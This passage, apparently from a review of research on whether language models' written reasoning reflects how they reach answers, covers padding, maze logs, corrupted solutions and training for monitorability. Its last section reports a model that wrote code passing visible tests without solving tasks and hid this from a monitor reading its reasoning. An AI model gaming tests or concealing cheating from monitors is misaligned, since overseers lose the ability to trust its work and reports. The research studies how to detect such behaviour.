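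Using the same probe to train and grade a model is risky, so the researchers looked for outside evidence. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 49% of the ordinary model's LiveCodeBench responses as faithful and 73% of ProFIL's. Another judge, comparing responses in pairs, found the ordinary model's more padded only 57% of the time. An easier difference to check is that 72% of the ordinary model's high-scoring responses restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution", while none of ProFIL's responses did.

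A simple length penalty didn't have the same effect. It shortened the LiveCodeBench responses by 8%, compared with only 4% for ProFIL, but raised the ratio to 0.374, so the model apparently cut useful text and kept the padding. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on pruned solutions.

The researchers also found that padded responses were more often correct, and they called the padding a "confidence ritual". Part of this correlation follows from defining padding as text after the first correct answer, since a response that never reaches a correct answer can't be padded. ProFIL acts only on that later text, so its results don't show that the earlier steps produced the answer.

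### Learning from another maze's solution

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the steps matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written steps were a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always explores the one with the lowest sum of distance already travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program can check every line of such a log, which isn't possible for ordinary prose.

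In the swapped condition, each maze came with its own correct path but the search log of a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path.

| Training text | Corridor mazes, tested on the same kind | Corridor mazes, tested on caves | Random walls, tested on the same kind | Random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Correct log and path | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
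| Swapped log and path | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they did as well as the others or much better. Their text described a search of some other maze, so they can't have used it to derive the path that followed. A second training run and a different shuffle gave similar results.

Models trained on a mix of the two kinds of log did worse than models trained on either kind alone. In a smaller experiment, models trained with a quarter, half or three-quarters of their logs swapped scored between 60% and 65% on corridor mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning, and *Position* (2025) makes the same argument.

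The swapped logs may work like the dots in the filler experiments. But they also contain coordinates and neighbouring cells, and a model can learn from these how a grid works. Training with rows of dots of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

Reward training then improved the paths but did not fix the logs. For the model trained on random walls with correct logs, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor model, which started with nearly perfect logs, validity rose slightly. The check is strict, since one faulty line invalidates a whole log, but the fall is to be expected when only the path is rewarded.

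The length of the text was also a poor guide to difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, gave the corridor model 100 grids with no walls. It solved five and sometimes wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The rank correlation between the length of its log and the length of the real search was 0.98 on corridor mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The model solved none of the random-wall mazes, so the second figure covers only failed attempts. A long text can evidently mean that a problem is unfamiliar, though these results provide little evidence about length when a model succeeds.

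### From small models to large ones

These small models were trained only on mazes. A pretrained model has already learned what numbers and words such as "therefore" usually mean, so it may learn differently from the same text. To check this, Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the logs in plain English.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with longer corridors | Caves | Random walls |
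|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct log and path | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped log and path | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper describes the Qwen results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but this overstates the similarity. With Qwen, correct logs gave better results than swapped ones on every kind of maze, and swapped logs were generally no better than no log. The paper acknowledges that Qwen may have been trained on similar puzzles in pretraining. The narrower finding that a model can solve a maze after writing an irrelevant log does carry over to Qwen.

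In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted more natural text, making various changes to 4,618 solutions written by a reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the changed solutions and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
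| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

The model could learn from solutions full of false arithmetic, presumably because it already knew arithmetic and was learning to work at length and check its steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found that a model can learn more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct human ones, because the model-written ones are closer to the way it already writes. But the order of the steps mattered, and when every digit was random the model stopped working altogether. So, unlike the small models' steps, a large model's steps can't be swapped with those from another problem. The maze experiments show that useful text can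 be meaningless, but not how often it is.

### Training for text that predicts the answer

Instead of asking whether the steps cause the answer, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, ask whether they help a reader predict what the model will do. Their reward compares a response's output o with all n chains of thought z that the model wrote for the same prompt x:

reward = (1/length of o) × [log π(o | x, z) − log of the average π(o | x, z_k) over all n chains]

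Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average across the four chains is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also limits how much the model can change which output follows a given text, to discourage the model from giving ordinary words private meanings.

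One experiment started with a Qwen2.5 7B model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model wrote code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and it hid this from a monitor that read its reasoning.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the task | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
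| New reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Longer text alone hardly helped the monitor. With the new reward and the limit, the monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating but still missed most of it. The model also cheated much less, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Anwar and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shift towards chains of thought that already led to honest code. This side effect was welcome here, but it means that the training changes a model's behaviour as well as what it reveals.

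The other drawback is that the reasoning gets longer. In this experiment, the average chain grew from 53 to 237 tokens. In another, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS 120B to reason briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow, and then applied the new reward. On hard science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost quality, as judged by a language model, and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost quality.

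A reward of this kind could lead a model to copy its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues deleted such copies and found that the monitors did almost as well. It is less certain whether the steps also came to matter more for the answer. On the science questions, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer was 41.9% for the original model and at most 45.5% after training, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

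After the training, monitors were better at predicting whether a distilled R1 model would give a safe answer on three sets of harmful requests, but cutting the model's reasoning short affected the outcome no more than before. The predictions seem to have improved because the model less often wrote a plan to comply and then gave an answer that didn't carry it out.
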